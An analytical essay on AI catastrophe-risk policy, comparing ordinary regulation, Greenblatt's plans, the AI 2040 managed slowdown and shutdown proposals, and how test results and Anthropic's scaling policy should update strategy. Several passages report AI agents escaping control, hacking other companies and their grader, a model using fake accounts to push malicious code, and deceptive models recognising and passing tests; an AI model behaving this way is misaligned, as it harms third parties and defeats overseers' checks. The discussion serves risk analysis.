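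Some people favour ordinary regulation because they think catastrophe is very unlikely. One of them is Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI. In July 2026 Lee responded to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown agreed between the United States and China. In the response, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Lee wrote that the plan seemed so implausible that it was hard to know where to start. Lee saw an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and people who don't, with each side barely able to believe that the other is serious.

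This disagreement is mostly about what a very capable AI could do, and only partly about how soon one will exist. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Lee. They argue that power depends on tools, resources and access as well as intelligence, and that people can limit an AI system's access to all of them. Some obstacles would also remain however intelligent the system was. A new drug may still need more than ten years of clinical trials, and chaos theory rules out a precise weather forecast a year ahead. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A and say so. The three-world model implies the same for someone like Carla, whose estimate is 1%.

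Others refuse to base policy on a catastrophe estimate. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, includes one from July 2024 arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. Nobody has past cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

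Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled whether it would. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the risk of an AI takeover is zero. Until then, they say, a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They say it should choose policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if its assumptions turn out to be wrong.

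That is a sensible test, but one of their own recommendations fails it. They want governments to encourage the release of open models, cautiously and for now, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The recommendation makes sense only if they think such an AI is unlikely, or at least far enough away for governments to change course, so they are relying on a rough probability without stating it. The asteroid comparison has a similar weakness, because astronomers had seven years to take more measurements and nobody knows whether AI researchers have that long.

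A person can also favor ordinary regulation because they think stronger measures would fail or do too much harm. Mowshowitz lists objections to Plan A, including that America would never do it, that China would never do it, and that controls on computing power lead to tyranny. Dean Ball, whom Willison (2026) quotes, raises a commercial problem with letting the government decide who may use new models. Developers earn back much of the cost of a frontier model in the few months before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is expensive.

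Someone could hold this view even with a catastrophe estimate of 30%. Under the general rule for comparing strategies, they would have to think that a halt is very unlikely to succeed or has very large downsides. They would still have reason to worry, and ordinary regulation wouldn't be their only option. If they thought alignment was hard but achievable, supporting careful development at the frontier might be a better choice.

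These three groups would vote for many of the same laws, but different developments should change their views. For example, a reliable way to check that China was keeping to an agreement should make a halt more attractive to someone who thought halts unworkable, but not to someone who thinks AI poses no danger that would justify one.

### How the position stands after the progress of 2026

In a September 2025 essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they had predicted that AI would affect the world slowly, not that it would improve slowly. Their defence is fair as far as the economy goes. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI's dangers make it abnormal, but he agreed that the economy so far looked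 normal, with average growth and unemployment below 5%. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people were adopting AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

Events that year counted more against their views about what AI can do. In the July lecture, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great creative leaps of human science, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. By the end of November, AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Narayanan could answer that he had always expected AI to do best at work that is easy to check, as proofs are. But checking a proof is much easier than thinking of one, and some of these proofs needed new ideas that specialists had failed to find for decades.

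The argument from slow adoption is weakest in AI research, where the progress matters most, because AI companies use their own models and don't have to wait for customers or regulators. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which suggests that this use is already having an effect. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the 2025 guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In his lecture, Narayanan likewise defended the framework "unless and until" something like that causes a sharp break with the past.

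In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both of their reports. The agents had dropped promising ideas after testing them on poor data, and when their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Two cases are very few, and the reviewers knew AI had written the reports. Still, this is useful evidence that in mid-2026 AI was much better at running experiments than at deciding which ones were worth running.

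In an essay about the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor explain why this weakness could matter so much, using a rule called Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up only a share of the work, then

overall speedup = 1 / (share not sped up + share sped up / speedup of that share)

Suppose AI does half of all AI research a hundred times faster and doesn't help with the rest. Research as a whole is then only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI sped up 90% of the work by the same amount, research would go about nine times as fast.

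METR's doubling is therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human judgement will keep holding AI research back, but also with that bottleneck being about to disappear. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year, which counts somewhat against Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan also argues that self-improving AI would still have to wait for clinical trials and other slow processes in the outside world. That is a good reason to doubt that such an AI would cure every disease within a month, but it doesn't show that people could control the AI.

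The most doubtful premise is that AI's risks arise in deployment rather than development. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to try a system on unimportant tasks first, and to shut it down and redesign it if it misbehaves. But the agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in 2026 and went on to hack other companies did harm without anyone having decided to trust them with that kind of access. Better defences at the hacked companies might have stopped them, as the resilience argument would predict. However, a law that regulates only the uses of AI would hardly have applied to those agents until they escaped.

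None of this affects the argument about concentrated power, because a licensing system could be abused or fail all at once no matter how capable AI becomes. Narayanan was still defending the framework in October on The Ezra Klein Show (*Intelligence Isn't Power*, 2026).

### The cost of being wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that if it is, it will probably be entirely wrong. This makes very low estimates hard to defend. Suppose someone gives the thesis a 95% chance of being right, and puts the risk of catastrophe at zero if it is right and 30% if it is wrong. The overall estimate is then 1.5%, which is 150 times Ball's figure of 0.01%. To get down to 0.01%, that person would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the thesis.

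If the framework is wrong, ordinary regulation would give up whatever a stronger strategy could have achieved. Under Alice's assumptions in the three-world model, careful development would have removed 18 percentage points of risk. Some of the damage would also be irreversible, since nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. And liability can't deter a company from risking a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise a version of this problem, writing that a careless company's eventual failure is little consolation if it might take civilisation down with it.

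Proponents of ordinary regulation argue that most of the measures they recommend would help whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. These include early-warning systems, better defences, incident reports and more technical experts in government. They say that only measures such as promoting open models could backfire, and that governments should be ready to drop those if the evidence changes. They add that if AI is a normal technology, drastic restrictions would delay its benefits and concentrate power while leaving hospitals and power grids as exposed as before.

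This reply is strong enough that the two sides' immediate demands overlap. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out several points of agreement with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides want developers to be open about their work and to face independent audits. They also want to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own or improving itself without monitoring. None of the three laws described above forbids unmonitored self-improvement.

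The reply depends on governments being able to change course in time. A government that waits for proof of danger before it starts locating AI chips, training inspectors and negotiating with China may not finish in time, because this work could take years. Narayanan and Kapoor say policymakers should become better prepared to change direction. That advice gives people with low estimates of the risk a reason to help fund something like MIRI's off switch, even if they expect never to use it.

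## Political will and the managed slowdown

Treaties, audits and off switches all depend on political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce AI risk. Two people with the same catastrophe estimate can reasonably choose different strategies because they expect different amounts of political will. Drafting a treaty is a good use of time for someone who thinks governments will soon be frightened enough to cooperate. Someone who expects governments to do nothing may do more good by joining a frontier company and improving its safeguards.

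Governments also have options besides halting AI or building it as fast as their rivals do. Under a managed slowdown, they agree to let frontier development continue, but at a limited pace that they can monitor.

### Greenblatt's five plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts strategies by how much political will they need. The plans differ mainly in lead time, or how long developers can spend on safety before less careful rivals catch up.

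| Plan | Political will | Lead time | What people do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Invest heavily in safety and raise AI capabilities slowly |
| B | The US government secures a lead | 1 to 3 years | Make a concentrated effort on safety |
| C | The leading company will spend its own lead on safety | 2 to 9 months | Prepare a quick and possibly "janky" handoff |
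| D | Hardly any, apart from a small team inside the company | Less than in Plan C | Use limited computing power to get safety research out of AI systems and prepare a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost none | Practically none | Try to create political will |

In a handoff, people leave AI systems to carry on the work, including the work of making later systems safe.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, with the other plans in between. The same person, with the same beliefs about how AI works, gives both figures. An overall estimate is the average of the risks under the five plans, weighted by how likely each plan's situation is:

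overall risk = (chance of A × risk under A) + … + (chance of E × risk under E)

Suppose Plans A and E were the only possibilities. Someone who gave Plan A a 50% chance would put the overall risk at 41%, and someone who gave it a 10% chance would put the risk at 68%. They could agree on every technical question and still differ by 27 percentage points, because estimating the risk of catastrophe partly involves predicting politics.

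The chance of each situation also affects which work is most useful. Suppose that Plan A's situation has a 10% chance of arising. Safety research that helps only under Plan A could then lower the overall risk by at most 0.7 points, even if it removed the whole of the remaining 7%. Suppose also that Plan D's situation has a 40% chance and carries a 50% risk. Research that cut this risk to 45% would lower the overall risk by 2 points. (Apart from the 7%, these figures are invented.)

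Greenblatt weighs chances against risks in this way and concludes that people should mostly work on Plans C and D, and that AI company staff and leaders are especially important. A small team with a modest share of its company's computing power can start on Plan D without waiting for a president to act.

Political campaigning can still do as much good as this work. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A removes 0.68 points of risk, so a campaign that made a strong agreement three points more likely would do slightly more good than the research in the illustration. If the agreement replaced Plan D instead, the campaign would have to make it nearly five points more likely. The case for concentrating on Plans C and D therefore depends on political will being hard to create.

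Good advice also depends on who receives it. A safety researcher can believe that everyone should stop and still advise one careful company not to stop alone. A LessWrong comment on *Seth Herd's Shortform* points out that even someone with a low or moderate p(doom) might want governments to end the race, because that would lower the risk further.

### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

Greenblatt also co-wrote the slowdown proposal that Alexander defends, and *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists him as one of its six authors. The AI Futures Project released the proposal in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

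The most basic principle of the managed slowdown is to buy time. Governments would forbid an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes too fast for people to follow. AI would keep improving, but at closer to its historical pace.

The authors also want "total research transparency". Companies would have to publish what they do in the data centres where they train frontier models, including their designs and training methods, while customers' conversations stayed private. *Total research transparency would be nice* explains how countries would use this information to decide what to forbid. Each would see the others' research, object to anything that looked dangerous, and perhaps agree on a ban. Each government would police its own companies, without a world regulator.

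Publication should also slow the race, because a company gains less from a discovery it has to share. But researchers like to publish, and some may work harder if they can. In the public discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a reader reported that co-author Romeo Dean had accepted this point and agreed that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Another principle is that AI should spread widely, so that companies in several countries reach similar levels. The authors fear that otherwise one to three companies could take over most of the world's jobs while choosing their models' values in private.

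The last principle is that countries must be able to reverse the progress they make under the deal. This is meant to address the computing power that would build up during a slowdown, possibly to ten or even a hundred times the original amount. If the deal collapsed, each side would be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began. The United States might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory.

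Tom Davidson, whose criticism appears in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 81*, doubts that this enforcement would hold. If it failed, the race that followed would be faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The worry is reasonable, since the arrangement has to work when the two governments trust each other least. A government that planned to leave the deal would try to protect its data centres first.

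### From 2028 to 2040

The authors expect AI to dominate the US presidential election of 2028, and they hope the winner will choose Plan A in 2029. In hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, countries then declare where their computing power is, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. After long negotiations, training resumes under the transparency rules.

In *Plan A by AI 2040*, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in the early 2030s. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost every task, they agree to a near-total pause in further capability gains. AI systems at that level then work on alignment under close supervision. If all goes well, governments hand some decisions over to AI in about 2040 and superintelligence follows. If the research fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

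This would be slow only compared with an intelligence explosion. In the story, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by 2036 or 2037. The government supports everyone else with a citizen's dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to *Introducing Plan A*. Zvi Mowshowitz finds the economic forecasts too optimistic, but thinks the plan would survive much slower growth. Slower growth probably wouldn't weaken the plan's safety argument, but it might reduce its political appeal, because a slowdown is easier to sell to people who expect it to make them rich.

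Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, doubts that a few months would be enough to solve alignment. A capable system with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late to respond, so developers couldn't rely on noticing faults and fixing them as they went. They would probably also have to stop several times and retrain a model with a different design. Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short if only humans did the research. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times faster than people, would need a few years.

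This is why the authors would wait until the mid-2030s for the long pause. Maxwell Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model of 2026, safe. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied that the plan is to get quickly to AI that matches top experts and only then pause. A year of delay could be far more productive then. But countries would get most of the benefit only after building very capable systems and keeping them under control.

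The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He recommends it because he thinks every alternative is worse. Under current conditions, he thinks humans would more likely than not lose control of AI.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk without Plan A is 55%, and that the plan would remove 40 points of that risk if countries adopted it. The overall risk is then 53% if the plan has a 5% chance of happening, the bottom of the authors' range, and 47% if it has a 20% chance, the top. Moving across the whole range therefore lowers the overall risk by only 6 points.

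Kokotajlo's figures do not fit neatly into the risk regimes. He thinks disaster is more likely than not, yet he recommends that frontier development continue under limits. The 15% risk he accepts under this plan is higher than many AI researchers' overall estimates and than the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. He accepts it because he compares the plan with what he thinks would happen without it.

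### Plan S and the use of extra time

*AI 2040* also includes Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier development. The AI Futures Project takes this plan seriously, and one of the authors wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". The project recommends against it mainly because the agreement would probably break down eventually, which is also Alexander's objection to any long halt. The project also expects that getting governments to agree to Plan S would be harder than getting them to agree to Plan A.

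Nate Soares of MIRI calls *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he prefers Plan S. He expects people working with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody should push to superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and he doubts that people would listen. But Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that Plan A might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, so attempting it "doesn't look completely fatal".

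Soares and Kokotajlo both think the risk is very high. They disagree about whether people can get trustworthy alignment research from AI that is too weak to escape their control. If so, ten years with expert-level AI might be worth more than fifty years without it. If AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for the hardest research, Plan A brings the danger closer without helping much.

Plan A therefore depends on alignment being difficult, but not so difficult that the deal fails before anyone solves it. If companies could solve the problem in a few months, there would be little reason to negotiate with China for years. The plan is most attractive to someone who thinks alignment is achievable but will take years longer than companies would allow themselves in a race.

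People who want a longer shutdown have to explain what they would do with the time. Barnett and Scher's idea of improving human intelligence came up in the discussion of *AI 2040*. One supporter argued that if people were three standard deviations more intelligent (about 45 IQ points), the world would have options that nobody can see today. An author replied that such a change would take at least 40 years or so, even if everything moved extremely quickly. The author added that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI are already very intelligent, and they are racing. More intelligence might help the world recognise the danger, but it could also help people build dangerous AI sooner.

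The time could also be used to improve institutions. The same author suggested that public debate might improve, that governments might start requiring developers to prove their systems safe, and that reliable lie detectors might make cheating harder. Another participant hoped that a century of political progress like Europe's since 1926 would make the great powers of 2126 as friendly as France and Germany are now. The comparison shows how much relations can improve in a hundred years, but that century also included the Second World War.

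### Controlling chips or ideas

The same participant suggested making a shutdown last by dismantling the industry that produces advanced chips. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories, and the specialised machines that print the finest circuits, and they would break up the teams who know how to build them. If the agreement later failed, countries might need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again, and they could use that time to negotiate another agreement.

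One *AI 2040* author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would have little advantage under Plan A, because everyone else would have far more computing power. In a world without advanced chips, the same project could become very powerful if it kept finding more efficient ways to train AI. The proposal's supporter replied that chips tend to wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. These obstacles make secret projects harder, but a government would need only one project to succeed.

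Officials might also find it easier to control chips than research, because counting factories and machines is much simpler than judging which new training methods are too dangerous, as regulators must do under Plan A. The supporter imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that seems to make its model smarter. An American agency with 200 staff, busy with complaints about bias and the environment, takes weeks to look into it, and by then other companies have copied the method. Nobody thinks it is worth a diplomatic crisis, so nothing happens. The supporter doubted that such a system could slow research by more than a factor of two.

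Other critics share Scher and colleagues' worry that more efficient training methods could defeat controls on chips. They want to stop researchers from sharing discoveries, almost the opposite of total transparency. An author answered that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if there were the political will and a way to limit the harm. The American and Chinese governments would both know the dangerous method, and secrecy would also make it easier for them to cheat on each other.

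Campaigns for a slowdown and a shutdown would begin in much the same way, because both need governments to locate chips, inspect data centres and agree on limits. The two sides could therefore campaign together for years before their disagreement affected what governments should do. One supporter of a shutdown expects it to require only two or three more steps than Plan A. On this view, the low chance of getting all of Plan A is no reason to prefer it to a shutdown. A shutdown might also be more popular with people who dislike technology companies, since Plan A involves automating most jobs. A defender of Plan A replied that long agreements often broke down in simulated negotiations.

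### Whether China and the United States would agree

*AI 2040* depicts an unusually wise American government but tries to portray other countries realistically. China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing the race. *Introducing Plan A* argues that an enforced tie is in China's interest if the likely alternative is that America gets superintelligence first.

One reader of *AI 2040* objected that a deal could be good for China as a whole but bad for its leaders, because it would make ordinary citizens much richer while reducing the leaders' power. Another reader answered that those leaders could lose everything if the United States won the race. Mowshowitz also reports a prediction that China would accept equality with America but not permanent American superiority, while America would insist on staying ahead. If that is right, there may be no terms that both governments would sign,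 however much they fear AI.

Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. Chinese companies rely heavily on American advances, so he expects a slowdown in America to slow China too. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That could still be right, since a company can catch up quickly by following the leader and then find it harder to go further.

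Stronger political will might also produce something quite different from Plan A. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government convinced of the danger could take over the AI companies. Voters already dislike the companies, and a takeover is easier to explain in a campaign than a verified treaty with China. A takeover might be a step towards a treaty, but it could also turn into the government-run race that Barnett and Scher call the US National Project.

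### Signs of political will in 2026

Political interest in AI had grown by 2026. Gardels, in *The Next US Presidential Election Will Be About AI*, writes that the 2028 race is shaping up to be the first "AI election", much as the AI Futures Project expects. He sees Democrats, Republicans and technology companies converging on the idea that the public should own a stake in AI's wealth. That idea resembles the citizen's dividend in Plan A, but supporting it does not mean agreeing to slow AI development. People who receive a share of AI companies' profits might become less willing to restrict those companies.

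Concern about catastrophe was much less common among legislators. *The current bottleneck is political will* reports that only 7% of members of Congress have publicly discussed the problem. It also points out that the United States still doesn't require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, although safety advocates have wanted this for years and the government's AI plan mentions it. Screening is cheap, and even Narayanan and Kapoor favour it. Congress has not required even that, so it is hard to believe it was close to accepting the costs of a global halt like the one Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek.

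Governments sometimes change course quickly, though. Mowshowitz notes that the White House's response to Claude Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier, and that it did slow some things down. In January 2020 hardly anyone expected governments to keep people at home for months and hand out trillions of dollars, but they did both in response to Covid. This is a reason to have a plan ready for a sudden rise in political will, even if one is unlikely in any given year.

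Smaller measures can also show whether there is political will. Greenblatt thinks Plan A is unlikely to happen but worth pushing for, partly because a weaker version would still help and could lead to a stronger one. He thinks verification and very strong transparency would help a lot by themselves. Kokotajlo lists nearer steps, including tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the share of computing power that companies may use for research, for example to 20%, with the rest reserved for customers. The limit on research would be the best test of political will, because companies would have to give up some of the speed they are competing for.

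## How evidence should change the strategy

People have to choose a strategy before they know how hard alignment is, so they need a way to find out if they chose wrongly. The obvious way is to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, but a model that passes every test could be either safe or hiding its aims. A capable model may work out when people are testing it and behave well until it has more to gain by behaving badly. This is one reason a pessimistic scenario could look like an optimistic one until very late, as Anthropic warned in 2023.

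### What a clean test result shows

The three-world model can show how much a test result should change someone's mind. Suppose, again with invented figures, that someone gives a 40% chance to an easy world, 40% to a middle world and 20% to a hard one. A developer then tests its latest AI system and finds nothing wrong. In an easy world this happens 95% of the time, because there is hardly anything to find. In a middle world it happens 50% of the time, because the system has real faults but hides them poorly. In a hard world it happens 90% of the time, because the system is good at hiding its aims.

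Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities. Multiply each world's starting probability by the chance of a clean result in that world:

easy: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38

middle: 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

hard: 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18

These add up to 0.76, and dividing each by that total gives 50%, 26% and 24%. The good news has made the hard world more likely. A clean result is mainly evidence against the middle world, so probability moves from the middle world to both the easy and hard worlds.

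| | Easy | Middle | Hard | Catastrophe risk under ordinary regulation | Chance of success a halt needs to beat careful development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| After a clean result | 50% | 26% | 24% | 37% | 21% |
| After a failed test | 8% | 83% | 8% | 50% | 50% |

The clean result lowers the catastrophe estimate from 40% to 37%, yet it strengthens the case for attempting a halt instead of careful development. A failed test raises the estimate to 50% but favours careful development, because it is strong evidence for the middle world, where care pays off. Someone choosing between those two strategies by the overall estimate alone would move the wrong way both times. (The last column ignores the cost of delay.)

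The same result can also raise one person's probability of a hard world and lower another's. Carla gives 99% to an easy world and 1% to a hard one, so she can't attribute a failed test to a middle world. The failure doubles her probability of a hard world to 2%, while the person in the table lowers theirs from 20% to 8%.

Repeating the test is of limited help. If the results were independent, the probability of the hard world would rise to 27% after four clean results and fall back below 20% only after thirteen. Real results are not independent, because a model that can fool one test can probably fool a similar one.

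### Telling easy worlds from hard ones

To tell an easy world from a hard one, researchers need a test that safe models pass much more often than deceptive ones. In the example, safe models pass 95% of the time and deceptive models pass 90% of the time, so the test hardly separates them. If researchers improved the test until deceptive models passed only 30% of the time, a clean result would cut the probability of a hard world from 20% to 9%.

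Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is optimistic about finding such tests, at least for systems near the level of human experts. It proposes half a dozen or more largely independent checks, such as looking inside the model for signs of concealed intentions, questioning it outside its usual role as an assistant, and monitoring it after release. A deceptive model would have to get past all of them. When a check found a problem, developers would look for the cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. If they kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and explain as best they could why alignment did not seem achievable. This is a rule for giving up on careful development, but it doesn't specify how many failures are enough.

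Nobody knows how often a deceptive model would pass these checks. Anthropic's essay suggests testing them by having a team with full knowledge of the checks train a misaligned model to pass them. If the team succeeds, the checks are inadequate, but if it fails, that is only indirect evidence of safety, because the team can build only a few of the many possible kinds of misaligned model.

The essay, which predates the incidents of 2026, also points out that essentially no model had turned out to be misaligned in a way that thorough testing clearly could not have caught. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a misaligned model that had passed every test would not yet have been identified as a failure.

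Retraining a model until it passes also makes the tests less informative. Suppose each version of a deceptive model has a 10% chance of passing, and the developer retrains and retests after each failure. The chance that some version passes is 41% after five attempts and 88% after twenty, even if retraining never makes the model safer. The essay suggests that developers with many good and varied checks might repeat this cycle thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three checks, a handful of attempts could be too many. Developers should therefore disclose how many versions failed before one passed.

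It can be hard to tell why a model's behaviour has improved, as a dispute from October 2026 shows. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the cause was better training or the models detecting that they were in a test.

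The improvement is evidence for a middle world if training caused it, but it is not reassuring if the models only became better at recognising tests, because the same scores would then fit a hard world. Researchers could learn more by changing whether a model believes the situation is real and checking whether its behaviour changes.

Amodei changed his strategy in September 2026 partly because of an obvious failure that summer, when OpenAI agents hacked other companies. He also cited the speed of AI progress. The agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thought equally misaligned agents with greater abilities could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

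By the logic of the example, a visible failure like this favours careful development over a halt, and Amodei's call for slower progress roughly fits this. He still rejects a halt, though he added in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. That promise depends on the company being willing to recognise that it was wrong.

### Anthropic's rules for stopping

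Anthropic has had written rules for responding to dangerous capabilities since September 2023. Version 2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, allowed the company to deploy or even store a model only if it was far enough below a danger threshold or the required safeguards were in place. This commitment applied whatever other companies did, so in principle Anthropic might have had to stop while its rivals carried on.

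Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

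Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must then match or exceed. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

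These rules do not cover a close race against a careless rival, the situation that most worries people who favour a halt. The omission is consistent with Anthropic's argument for building frontier AI at all, but it means that having a dangerous model does not by itself require the company to stop.

The threshold that has mattered most concerns AI's contribution to AI research. A company crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation. Dramatic acceleration means that the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and that it seems likely to speed up further. If a normal year of progress is equivalent to multiplying a model's effective scale by 9, a year at double the rate multiplies it by

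9 × 9 = 81

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for later models, not on its observations of the models it already had. A day earlier, Anthropic had released documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold, and Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

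METR had thought it plausible that Anthropic's models from mid-July had already crossed the threshold. If so, the warning came almost four months late. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in that time as it used to make in eight months.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security projects, comprehensive records of AI development that the company can search for problems, and systematic tests of alignment. If a model crosses the threshold and the company leaves important information out of its public risk report, it must let an outside expert review the full version. But the delays the policy promises depend on what competitors are doing. Read literally, some duties also apply only when a particular model has crossed the threshold, so a forecast about future models may not trigger them.

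Anthropic did slow down voluntarily that month. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to secure its models against theft and improve alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). And it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days.

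These delays put a company at a disadvantage in a close race, and The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. They are also evidence that a company can respond to danger even when no rule requires it. But the gap between 14 days and 60 is about what one would expect when a company has to decide for itself how much to slow down while its competitors keep going.

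### Safe because it is weak

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. METR assessed that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

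METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. A critical conclusion published on those terms deserves more weight than a favourable one would.

Agreement about the level of risk can hide disagreement about how long it will last. A simple illustration multiplies three chances together:

risk = chance of dangerous aims × chance of being able to act on them × chance that nobody stops it

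If these are 20%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.1%. Suppose the model becomes more capable and the middle figure rises to 50%, while the developer's understanding of the model's aims and ability to stop it stay the same. The risk is then 5%, fifty times as high. If the original estimate had been low because the chance of dangerous aims was low, the same improvement in capabilities would have mattered much less.

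Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its own argument could fail. Models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Each would weaken an argument that depends on capability limits. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

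A low 2026 estimate of catastrophe risk is a reason to use the time before models become more capable and to set a date for checking the estimate again, but it is a poor reason to settle on ordinary regulation for the years ahead.

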